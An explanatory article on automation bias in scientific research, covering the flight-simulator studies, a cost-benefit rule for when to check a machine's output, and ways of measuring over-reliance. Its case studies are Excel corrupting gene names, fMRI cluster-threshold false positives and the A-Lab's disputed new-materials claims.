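# Automation bias in AI-assisted scientific research

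## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. The machine can be a cockpit warning system, a statistics package, a program that reads X-rays or a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions, write and code. In each case, a person has other information, or could easily get it, but follows the machine's output anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in aviation, monitoring work and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

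Scientists now give machines a lot of work in which automation bias could do damage. They run analyses in software they did not write, let models label data and screen abstracts, and ask LLMs for code, references and comments on manuscripts. Measuring how often they trust the results too much requires a definition that distinguishes automation bias from sensible reliance on a good instrument.

### Commission, omission and the neighbouring terms

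Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s to explain mistakes in highly automated cockpits. They distinguished commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong machine output, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A biologist makes a commission error if she reports a wrong figure from a faulty program, and an omission error if she overlooks duplicated samples because her data-cleaning tool raised no warning.

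Early evidence of automation bias came from flight simulators. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how Mosier and colleagues tested pilots with a simulated engine fire in 1992. An automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. In other trials, pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and a crew-alert system reported an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots had heard beforehand about five other signs of a real fire. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that such an alert alone would not be enough to diagnose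 a fire.

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, the term human-factors researchers use for poorer detection of malfunctions when a machine runs the system than when a person does. Complacency describes lax monitoring, whereas automation bias describes what people decide, but the two overlap heavily in omission errors. Jovchevski and his co-authors distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the machine without looking at evidence they could easily have consulted, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite having seen contrary evidence.

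Over-reliance means accepting machine outputs that one should have rejected or checked, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring outputs that were right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is a state of mind. A researcher can distrust a program and still use its answer to meet a deadline. Deference is a neutral term for adopting a machine's output in place of one's own judgement, whether or not this is justified.

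### The 1999 flight experiment

People miss things in every monitoring job, with or without a computer, so a pilot missing something is little evidence of automation bias by itself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared 80 students on a simulated flight task, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

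Each student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. The student had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in total across eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long. The aided students also had a panel on the same screen that announced events and recommended the response. The experimenters programmed it to give no alert for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. They told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

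| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The gap between the miss rates of 41% and 3% is the central result. Both groups faced the same six events with the same gauges in view, so general inattention cannot explain why one group missed so many more. The commission rate of 65% has no such comparison, because the unaided group received no instructions from an aid. It is still striking, because the aided students could have caught each wrong instruction by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

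Over the whole session, the aided students did better than the unaided ones by five events in a hundred. The aid introduced a new type of error, but it was right far more often than it was wrong. According to the published abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but that holds only for the events on which the aid failed.

The students also underestimated the aid, which announced 94% of events correctly; their average estimate was about 81%. Overestimating its accuracy therefore does not explain their behavior well. Something else made them look at the gauges less, and later work on causes examines what it was. The experiment establishes that the effect exists, but its percentages do not carry over to a laboratory, because the participants were undergraduates with ten minutes of practice and the aid, which failed on 12 events in 100, was much less reliable than most scientific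 instruments.

### When deference is justified

Scientists have to take most of science on trust. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued this using a particle-physics paper that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then examined millions of pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47. Hardwig wrote that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was arrived at, and none of them could have done the experiment alone.

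He argues that person B can rationally believe a claim if B has good reason to think that person A, who has evidence for it, carried out a proper inquiry. B does not have the evidence and may lack the training even to understand it. B's reasons concern A's competence and are not themselves evidence for the claim. If B insisted on thinking everything through alone, B's beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. The chain of trust can be long, but it has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

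Hardwig's argument about people applies only partly to machines. A chemist who trusts a spectrometer still depends on a chain of people, because engineers built and calibrated it. When an LLM produces a reference or a paragraph of analysis, there may be no one in the chain who ever examined that particular claim. The user's grounds for believing it then have to come from the model's record on similar questions or from checking the claim.

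Jovchevski and his co-authors accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify, or could verify only with unreasonable delay. They also consider contrary evidence inaccessible if obtaining it would be unreasonably burdensome. An analyst whose employer allows a few seconds per decision may approve many wrong outputs, but under this account the fault is misuse of the system, not automation bias.

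In the hard cases, people form a correct judgement and then abandon it when the machine's output contradicts it. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

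A sceptic can object that an expert who feels unsure, and knows that the system has a good record, is sensible to defer to it. Jovchevski and his co-authors reply that over-trust depends on how good the system is, not on how confident the user feels. That seems right as a definition, but it does not make each of the 38 spoiled estimates a case of bias, because anyone who follows a better-informed adviser will sometimes abandon a correct answer. It is more telling that when these experts switched, they did more harm than good, at least by count.

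### When a check is worth making

Hardwig observed that scientists repeat other people's experiments only if the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. The same two conditions make up most of a rule for when to check a machine's output.

Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of the check. This last quantity is the verification cost: the time, skill and attention needed to find out whether the output is right. Without a check, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. With one, the researcher pays *c* for certain and still expects to lose *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L* through errors that slip past. The check is worth making when it saves more than it costs:

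*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an uncaught error would lead to 100 hours of rework, and a two-hour check catches 60% of errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 hours, which is more than it takes. If only 2% are wrong, it saves an average of 1.2 hours, and the researcher does better to skip it. The break-even point is an error rate of one in thirty.

A weak check may take more time than it saves. Suppose the researcher asks a second LLM to review the first one's work, and the two tend to make mistakes on the same items. Because their errors are correlated, *d* might drop to 0.3. Even at a 5% error rate, the check would then save only 1.5 hours and take 2.

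Formal models of checking lead to similar rules. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) concerns software agents that pass work along a chain, where each can choose a stronger or weaker check on what it receives. For a fixed error rate in the incoming work, a stronger check is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the loss from an error, multiplied by the chance that the agent has inherited one and by the extra share of inherited errors the check would detect. Checking the inputs does not address mistakes that the agent then makes itself.

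*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds two realistic features. Deeper checks take more work, because a first look finds the obvious errors and the remaining ones may require recomputation or a specialist. And a person who catches an error still has to redo the task. If redoing it takes 10 hours in the example above, the saving at a 5% error rate falls from 3 hours to 2.7. In that model, a small difference in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly change the best policy from checking delegated work to not checking it, so two competent researchers may have good reason to treat the same tool differently.

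In practice, *e* is hard to estimate. A researcher may know roughly how often a tool fails, but *e* is the chance that this particular output is wrong, which rises when a result looks odd or conflicts with other evidence. In the flight experiment, a gauge that contradicted the aid pushed *e* close to 1, and reading the gauge took almost no effort. *L* also depends on whose losses are counted. A published error mostly harms the people who build on it, so a check may be worthwhile for the field even when it isn't for the author.

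### Measuring over-reliance

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the machine's answer, and answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four informative outcomes. When the person starts out right and the machine is wrong, keeping their answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. When the person starts out wrong and the machine is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping their answer is a failure to use good advice. If the two agree from the start, the result doesn't show whether the person relied on the machine.

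Researchers summarise such data in several ways. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the machine's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is how far people move towards the machine's figure, as a share of the gap between that figure and their first answer. Someone who first says 40, sees 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, which is a weight of 0.75. Both measures require a record of the person's answer before they see the machine's. Scientists at work often see the machine's output before they have formed a view, and an answer seen first pulls later judgement towards it even when the person means to judge independently. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. An experiment that collects the human answer first will miss some of it.

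The over-reliance rate is a simpler measure that requires only the final decisions. It is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. For example, a person working alone would get 80% of 200 yes-or-no items right, and the machine is wrong on 20 of the items. When shown the machine's answers, the person decides as follows.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
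| Machine wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, but the person is still right on 171 + 8 = 179 items, an accuracy of 89.5%. That is well above the 80% expected without help and slightly below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer without checking it.

This person has some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, rejecting 40% of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the right ones. But right outputs are nine times as common, so 9 of the 17 rejections are mistakes, and the person ends up with one fewer correct item than if they had accepted everything. More suspicion could lower accuracy further. If the person caught 14 of the 20 errors but also rejected 18 right outputs, the over-reliance rate would halve to 30% and accuracy would fall to 88%.

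For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that how well people catch AI errors must be measured together with how well they leave correct output alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures loss against the payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker would achieve with the same information, and splits that loss in two. One part comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and the other from failing to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In the 200-item case, always following or always ignoring the machine does no better than 90%, so nearly all the room for improvement lies in telling good answers from bad ones.

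The rate also needs a baseline. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would get about 4 of those 20 items wrong anyway, if they were no harder than the rest, and on a yes-or-no question any wrong answer would match the machine's. So some of the 12 acceptances may not be due to the machine. In the flight experiment, the unaided students provided the baseline, and their rate of 3% showed that little of the 41% was ordinary oversight. Many studies of working scientists have no unaided group.

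All these measures are harder to apply to LLMs. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's answer can be partly right, and that a user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion, or absorb its framing over a long exchange with no single moment of acceptance. The over-reliance rate works best when the output can be split into pieces that someone can mark right or wrong, so it suits lists of references and data labels much better than a page of interpretation.

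### Three tests for a case of automation bias

Outside the laboratory, evidence usually arrives as an incident or a survey, without controlled conditions. Three tests help to decide whether a given case shows automation bias:

1. The output was wrong or incomplete.
2. Evidence against it was available at reasonable cost.
3. People would have done better if they had given the output less weight.

The first test misses bias when a researcher accepts a correct answer for no good reason. The researcher has still given the answer too much weight, but an outsider cannot tell this from the result.

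What counts as reasonable in the second test depends on the checking rule and the person's role. Jovchevski and colleagues propose that evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise it as contradictory. For example, a biostatistician should notice an impossible sample size but has no comparable way of noticing a fault deep inside a compiled library.

The third test is the most demanding because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. The flight experiment meets it for the twelve events on which the aid failed, since a look at the gauges would have given the right response. But the students did better with the aid over the session as a whole, so this does not show that they should have switched it off. Likewise, the person with the 200 items would lose about 19 correct answers by ignoring the machine altogether. To show that this person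 gave the machine too much weight, one would have to find something that distinguished the 12 accepted errors from the 171 good answers and that the person could have seen at the time.

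## Unchecked research software in genetics and brain imaging

Research software introduced errors into the scientific literature long before scientists had LLMs. In genetics, a spreadsheet program turned gene names into dates, an error anyone could have spotted within a minute. In brain imaging, standard statistics packages reported activity where there was none far more often than their users supposed, and it took millions of analyses to expose the fault.

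### Gene symbols that became dates

Geneticists refer to genes by short symbols such as SEPT2 and MARCH1. When a user types or pastes one of these into Microsoft Excel, or opens a text file containing one, Excel treats it as a date and displays 2-Sep or 1-Mar. Excel stores the date as the number of days since the start of 1900 and doesn't keep the original symbol, so reformatting the cell as text produces a five-digit number. Excel also reads some identifiers containing an E as numbers in scientific notation, so 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+19.

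Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004) reported in *Mistaken Identifiers* that Excel was automatically changing some gene names, after two of their own programs kept rejecting names as unknown. They listed 30 vulnerable names, including the tumour suppressor DEC1, and found the same type of error in LocusLink, a carefully curated public database. They published workarounds and a script that detects the errors, and asked that Excel no longer make these conversions by default.

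Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) measured how common the errors were in supplementary files, the data tables that accompany papers. The researchers used scripts to find columns of gene symbols and search them for dates and similar conversions, and opened every suspect file to confirm the result. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger survey, which used software that also recognised the five-digit numbers.

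| | 2016 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 18 journals, 2005–2015 | Open-access genomics papers, 2014–2020 |
| Papers with gene lists in Excel | 3,597 | 11,117 |
| Papers with gene-name errors | 704 (19.6%) | 3,436 (30.9%) |

The higher figure does not show that practice got worse. Five-digit numbers accounted for 15.7% of the affected files that Abeysooriya and colleagues classified, which would explain about five of the eleven percentage points between the surveys. Their sample also covered far more journals. Within that sample, the yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33% from 2014 to 2020. The 2016 survey received a lot of attention in the technology press and on social media, but it made no visible difference to the rate.

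### Why the warnings failed

A warning about Excel works only if every researcher who handles a file remembers it every time. Someone can format a column correctly and then export it as plain text, which loses the formatting. As The Verge explained in 2020, Excel may then turn the gene symbols into dates when the next person opens the file. Excel did not notify users of the conversion, and for most of the period they could not switch it off. A few wrong entries are also hard to see among thousands of rows.

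Advice about which spreadsheet programs were safer for gene names went out of date. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that LibreOffice converted some gene names to dates and Google Sheets left them alone. Five years later, Abeysooriya and colleagues found the reverse. Language settings can cause other conversions. The gene AGO2 has appeared as a date in August, probably because Excel was set to a language such as Italian or Spanish.

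Ziemann and colleagues offered journals scripts to screen files automatically, but by 2021 editors still had no such systems. *BMC Bioinformatics*, which published the original warning in 2004, had errors in 13.8% of its papers with Excel gene lists in the 2016 survey and in 24.7% in the 2021 survey.

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the names of human genes, eventually replaced every human gene symbol that Excel converted to a date, according to *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*, by Bruford, Braschi and colleagues. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, told The Verge that the committee had renamed about 27 genes, and that Microsoft had little incentive to change a popular feature for such a limited use.

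Renaming did not help with old files or with most other species. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms. *Gene Updater* reports that, of 81 files with gene symbols published by several journals in June 2022, 28 (35%) contained date errors. That sample is small and was found through a website that tracks such errors, so the rate may not be typical.

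Microsoft made the conversion optional for all users of current Excel versions in October 2023. Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* describes a setting that turns it off and an optional warning that appears when a text file is about to trigger it. But the setting does not work while a macro is running, and according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, conversion is still the default, so researchers who don't know about the problem are no better protected than they were in 2004.

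### A check that takes a minute

The gene files meet all three tests for automation bias fairly easily. The entries were wrong, and a person with no knowledge of statistics or programming could find them by sorting the column, which brings dates and numbers to the top. Anyone who had trusted the file a little less and sorted it before publication would have caught nearly all the errors.

Applying the checking rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose 30% of papers with gene lists contain an error, and sorting the list and looking through it takes two minutes and always catches the error. The check is then worthwhile if an uncaught error would waste more than about seven minutes. The researchers who publish the list may lose less time than that, since their conclusions seldom depend on a few symbols in a supplementary table. The error mostly harms other researchers who reuse the table. In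 166 of the 987 affected files in the 2016 survey, nothing else in the file identified the original gene, so a reader could not correct the entry.

This comes close to a pure omission error, because Excel gave no warning and people missed the problem. Ziemann and colleagues found errors in the first few lines of some files, which suggests that nobody had reviewed them properly. However, neither survey covered what researchers had assumed about the software. Some may have trusted Excel not to change their data, while others may never have thought about the file, and the published tables would look the same in both cases.

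### What a cluster threshold guarantees

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity in small cubes called voxels. A typical scan has roughly 50,000 of them, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, and the software runs a statistical test on each. With a 5% error rate per test, about 2,500 voxels would appear active by chance. Correcting each voxel's test strictly enough to prevent this also hides many real effects.

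Most researchers therefore look for clusters of neighbouring voxels, since chance is less likely to produce a large group than a single point. The software proceeds in two steps:

1. It keeps every voxel that passes a first cutoff, the cluster-defining threshold, which is usually *p* = 0.01 or *p* = 0.001.
2. It joins neighbouring survivors into clusters and discards those below a minimum size.

The software sets the minimum cluster size so that, if there were no real effect anywhere in the brain, only 5% of analyses would report any cluster. Statisticians call this percentage the familywise error rate. A looser first cutoff lets more voxels through, but it is legitimate in principle because the software should compensate by requiring larger clusters.

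Calculating the right size requires assumptions about noise. The packages assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and that the images are equally smooth throughout the brain. If the similarity extends further than the curve allows, chance produces large clusters more often than the software predicts.

### Three million analyses of people doing nothing

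Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the guarantee in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of healthy people resting in the scanner and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task on a fixed timetable. They drew random groups and used the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, to look for activation within one group or to compare two groups. Since nobody had performed the task, any significant cluster counted as a false positive. For each combination of settings, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with new random groups and counted the runs that reported at least one significant cluster. The study took 3 million analyses.

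| Method | Runs with a false positive (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Voxel by voxel | Mostly below 5% |
| Clusters, first cutoff *p* = 0.001 | Almost always above 5%, sometimes only slightly |
| Clusters, first cutoff *p* = 0.01 | Often 50% or more |
| Permutation test | About 5%, with exceptions for single groups |

The highest rate was 70%, which *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?* (Reimers, 2016) quotes from the abstract. The permutation test reshuffles the data many times to see how large a cluster chance produces, so it does not need the assumptions about noise. Its success suggested that those assumptions were the cause. When the researchers measured how similarity declined with distance in real scans, they found a much longer tail than the Gaussian curve has.

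An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), also covers a shortcut that many researchers used. They applied a first cutoff of *p* = 0.001 and then kept any cluster of at least 10 voxels, instead of calculating a minimum cluster size. For nearly all the software tools, the shortcut gave a false positive in 50% to 90% of runs.

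While testing the packages, Eklund and his co-authors found a 15-year-old bug in 3dClustSim, the AFNI program that calculates cluster sizes. The bug made the program underestimate how often chance produces a cluster of a given size, so results looked more significant than they were. AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015, according to a preprint passage quoted on Stanford's reproducibility site. The bug affected only AFNI, so it cannot explain the high rates in SPM and FSL.

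### Replies and a corrected estimate

In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), Cox and other maintainers of AFNI disputed several of the study's claims, including that the bug had contributed significantly to AFNI's particularly high error rates. They also added a permutation test and a longer-tailed noise model to the package.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the theory behind SPM, which their research centre develops. They argued that the formula for cluster size is an approximation that holds only for high cutoffs, that specialists knew this well, and that the usual *p* = 0.001 is strict enough. They got acceptable error rates when they repeated the two-group comparison at that cutoff with voxels close to the original size. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) also pointed out, in a commentary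 on the study, that its results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the images.

Another objection was that resting scans might contain real signals. Flandin and Friston noted that every volunteer had the same imaginary timetable, so anything that happened at the same moment in everyone's scan could look like activation. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, tested this by giving each person a different random timetable and comparing two imaginary tasks, but the false-positive rates did not fall.

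They did find contamination in the single-group tests, including signals from a large vein in scans from Oulu in Finland. After they removed the artefacts and used two-sided tests, the permutation test's false positive rate returned to about 5%, but FSL's standard method still produced too many false positives. The objection therefore explains why the permutation test sometimes failed, but it does not explain all of the cluster formula's false positives. Nobody in the exchange made a good case for *p* = 0.01, and the remaining disagreement is about how well *p* = 0.001 performs.

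The study's most famous number was wrong. Its summary said that the results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the figure and roughly estimated that about 3,500 papers were affected. He assumed that 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a cutoff of *p* = 0.01 or looser. The journal initially declined to publish a correction, saying it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues put the number at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

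Even those papers are not necessarily wrong. A 70% chance of at least one false positive does not mean that 70% of reported findings are false, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) points out. A large cluster with a *p*-value far below 0.05 could well remain significant in a better analysis, but one just under the threshold deserves little confidence. For most studies, nobody can check whether the findings hold because the researchers did not share the data needed to redo the analysis.

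### Who could have checked the packages

Researchers' choice of cutoff shows that they deferred to the software. Nichols published a breakdown of 480 studies, mostly from 2010 and 2011, by package and cutoff. FSL's default was *p* = 0.01 and SPM's was *p* = 0.001.

| | FSL | SPM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in the sample | 68 | 298 |
| Used *p* = 0.01 | 44 (65%) | 20 (7%) |
| Used *p* = 0.001 | 11 (16%) | 206 (69%) |

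FSL users had no obvious scientific reason to need a looser cutoff. Most users of both packages seem to have accepted the default or copied colleagues who had. This worked out fairly well for SPM users, so the same habit led to very different error rates depending on which default the developers had chosen.

Whether this was automation bias depends mainly on the second test, that evidence against the output was available with reasonable effort. For most users it was not. A laboratory with scans of 20 volunteers could not have measured the false-positive rate, which took hundreds of shared scans and a great deal of computing, and a false cluster looked no different from a real one. In *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Brown and Behrmann credit *Cluster failure*, published when fMRI was more than 20 years old, with the first use of large-scale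 experimental data, instead of simulations, to test these methods.

If the weakness of low cutoffs was as well known as Flandin and Friston say, specialists who knew about it could have changed the defaults or added a warning to the software. Users could also have run a permutation test, but they would have needed a reason to doubt the standard result. The fault therefore lies mostly with how the field validated its tools, and less with the individuals who trusted them.

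On the third test, giving the software less weight would have helped only researchers who replaced its answer with a better one. Nichols estimated that 13,000 papers had used no correction for multiple tests, and the 10-voxel shortcut was at least as unreliable as the worst cluster setting. Researchers who distrusted the packages' calculations and used either of these alternatives instead would have gained nothing.

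The excuse became weaker once the results were public. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* covers 270 later studies that used clusters. Of these, 121 had a cutoff looser than *p* = 0.001 and 21 did not report one. Only about 23% of the FSL studies used *p* = 0.001 or stricter, compared with 20% in the earlier sample. Some of these researchers had probably finished their analyses before *Cluster failure* appeared. The others could have avoided the worst setting by changing one number, so keeping it is much harder to defend.

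## An autonomous laboratory and its disputed new materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Unlike most users of the brain-imaging packages, who had no practical way to check them, experts could see problems in the graphs that the A-Lab's developers published. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists objected within days, and one group later concluded that none of the compounds was new. In 2026 the authors lowered the count to 36 of 57 and stopped claiming that the compounds were new to science.

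### From prediction to product

The A-Lab makes crystalline solids, mostly oxides and phosphates, by heating mixed powders until they react. The process had six steps:

1. **Targets.** The researchers began with the Materials Project, a public database of known crystals and of crystals that exist only in calculations. They took entries that the database marked as theoretical and that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. After removing compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of published recipes, they had 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would survive in air, and the team chose 58 with readily available ingredients.
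2. **Recipes.** Models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature for each target.
3. **Synthesis.** Robots weighed and mixed the powders, held them at that temperature for four hours and ground up the product.
4. **Measurement.** An X-ray diffractometer scanned the powder for eight minutes.
5. **Identification.** A neural network named the compounds in the sample, and a second program fitted the measurements to estimate how much of each was present.
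6. **Decision.** If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stopped. Otherwise an algorithm looked for a better recipe.

The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 37% of them produced their target. Because the laboratory acted on the software's identifications, it stopped looking for a better recipe if the software wrongly identified a product as the target. The researchers analysed a product by hand when the automated fit was poor.

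### What a diffraction pattern shows

The atoms in a crystal form regular layers. X-rays that scatter off these layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, so a detector sweeping through the angles records a series of sharp peaks. The positions of the peaks depend mainly on the spacing of the layers. Their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A mixture produces the overlapping patterns of all its compounds.

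To identify a sample, a chemist proposes a list of compounds and calculates the pattern they would produce. Software then adjusts details such as the atomic spacing and the share of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible, a process called Rietveld refinement. A good fit shows that the proposed mixture could have produced the pattern, but a different mixture might fit just as well. Anyone who claims a new compound therefore has to show that it explains the pattern better than known compounds do.

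Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can be especially hard to tell apart. In an ordered crystal containing magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal has its own fixed positions, while in the disordered version the two metals are scattered at random over those positions. Both versions have the same framework, so they share most of their diffraction peaks. Ordering may add a few small peaks or change the heights of others, but these differences can be too small to detect if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. Tin and antimony, which are neighbours in the periodic table, scatter X-rays almost identically.

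The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals, because standard calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom in one place. So it can contain an ordered version of a compound that chemists have only seen in disordered form, and mark it as theoretical. If a laboratory tries to make the ordered version but produces the known disordered one, the diffraction pattern may be mistaken for evidence of a new material.

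### The re-analysis

According to VentureBeat, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised concerns on social media and in a letter to *Nature* within days of publication. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covered the 41 products and two more that the A-Lab team had made with manual intervention. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample. The researchers looked for four types of error in the other 36.

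| Error | Products affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted too badly to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The fitted structure was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Many products had more than one error, and only one had none. Five were lead antimony oxides whose disordered versions chemists had described in the 1980s. In a zinc nickel antimony oxide, the predicted order would have produced a strong peak at 17.9 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. For a magnesium copper vanadium oxide, the peak that would distinguish the ordered structure would have been at 9.3 degrees, below the 10 degrees at which the A-Lab's scans started.

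Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted. Other chemists had already reported all three, so by their re-analysis the lab had made no new materials.

The critics' evidence was limited because they reconstructed the measurements from published graphs and did not refit every product. They did not claim that their fits were definitive. For many products, they showed that a known compound explained the data as well as the claimed new one, which does not prove that the new compound was absent. But the burden of proof lay with the team that had claimed the discoveries.

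The identification software had also been trained and tested on little data, given how varied the samples were. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplement that they trained the refinement program on eight patterns of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two others. They trained it to reduce the numerical gap between the calculated and measured curves. Leeman and colleagues point out that this number is not enough to judge a fit. A missing peak can rule out a proposed structure, while a slightly wrong peak shape may hardly matter, yet both can worsen the score by the same amount.

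The refinement was also a weak check on the neural network because it took its list of compounds from the network. It could reveal a bad fit but could not identify a compound the network had missed, so the two programs were likely to make correlated errors. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinements were at a "completely novice human level".

### The defence and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reported that he presented further data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

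This is a reasonable defence of leaving the software's work uncorrected, since corrections by hand would hide how well the system performs alone. However, counting the demonstration's successes still requires an independent check, and the paper's title referred to "novel materials", which readers would have taken as a claim about chemistry.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues eventually did such a check for their *Author Correction*, refining all the patterns by hand, and *Nature* had reviewers assess the results. The correction lists 36 of the 40 reported successes as confirmed and the other four as inconclusive. It also removes one more compound, which had been in the training data by mistake. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, dates the correction to January 2026. The amended article is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis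 of inorganic materials*.

| | As published in 2023 | As corrected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets made | 41 of 58 (71%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Earlier reports of the targets | None known for 52 of 58 | Same or closely related compositions for many |
| Meaning of "new" | Not previously made, as far as the authors knew | New to the prediction platform |

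The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 as in the re-analysis. The A-Lab team also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material, because disorder can change properties such as magnetism and conductivity. The two groups can therefore agree on what a sample contains and still disagree about whether the A-Lab succeeded.

That difference does not excuse the 18 poor fits, but the authors have since replaced the automated fits with manual ones. They say each of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included, and they acknowledge that many samples contain prominent by-products. The corrected article is still good evidence that robots can plan and run hundreds of syntheses with little help, which was a large part of the original achievement.

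### How autonomous laboratories check their products now

Ceder's group has since built an analysis tool that addresses the main criticism. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches through combinations of known compounds, refines the promising ones and reports every combination that fits well. If several do, a human expert or a further measurement is needed to choose between them. This makes it harder to overlook a mundane explanation. But the tool is not designed to determine which atoms occupy which places, so it cannot establish whether a compound is ordered.

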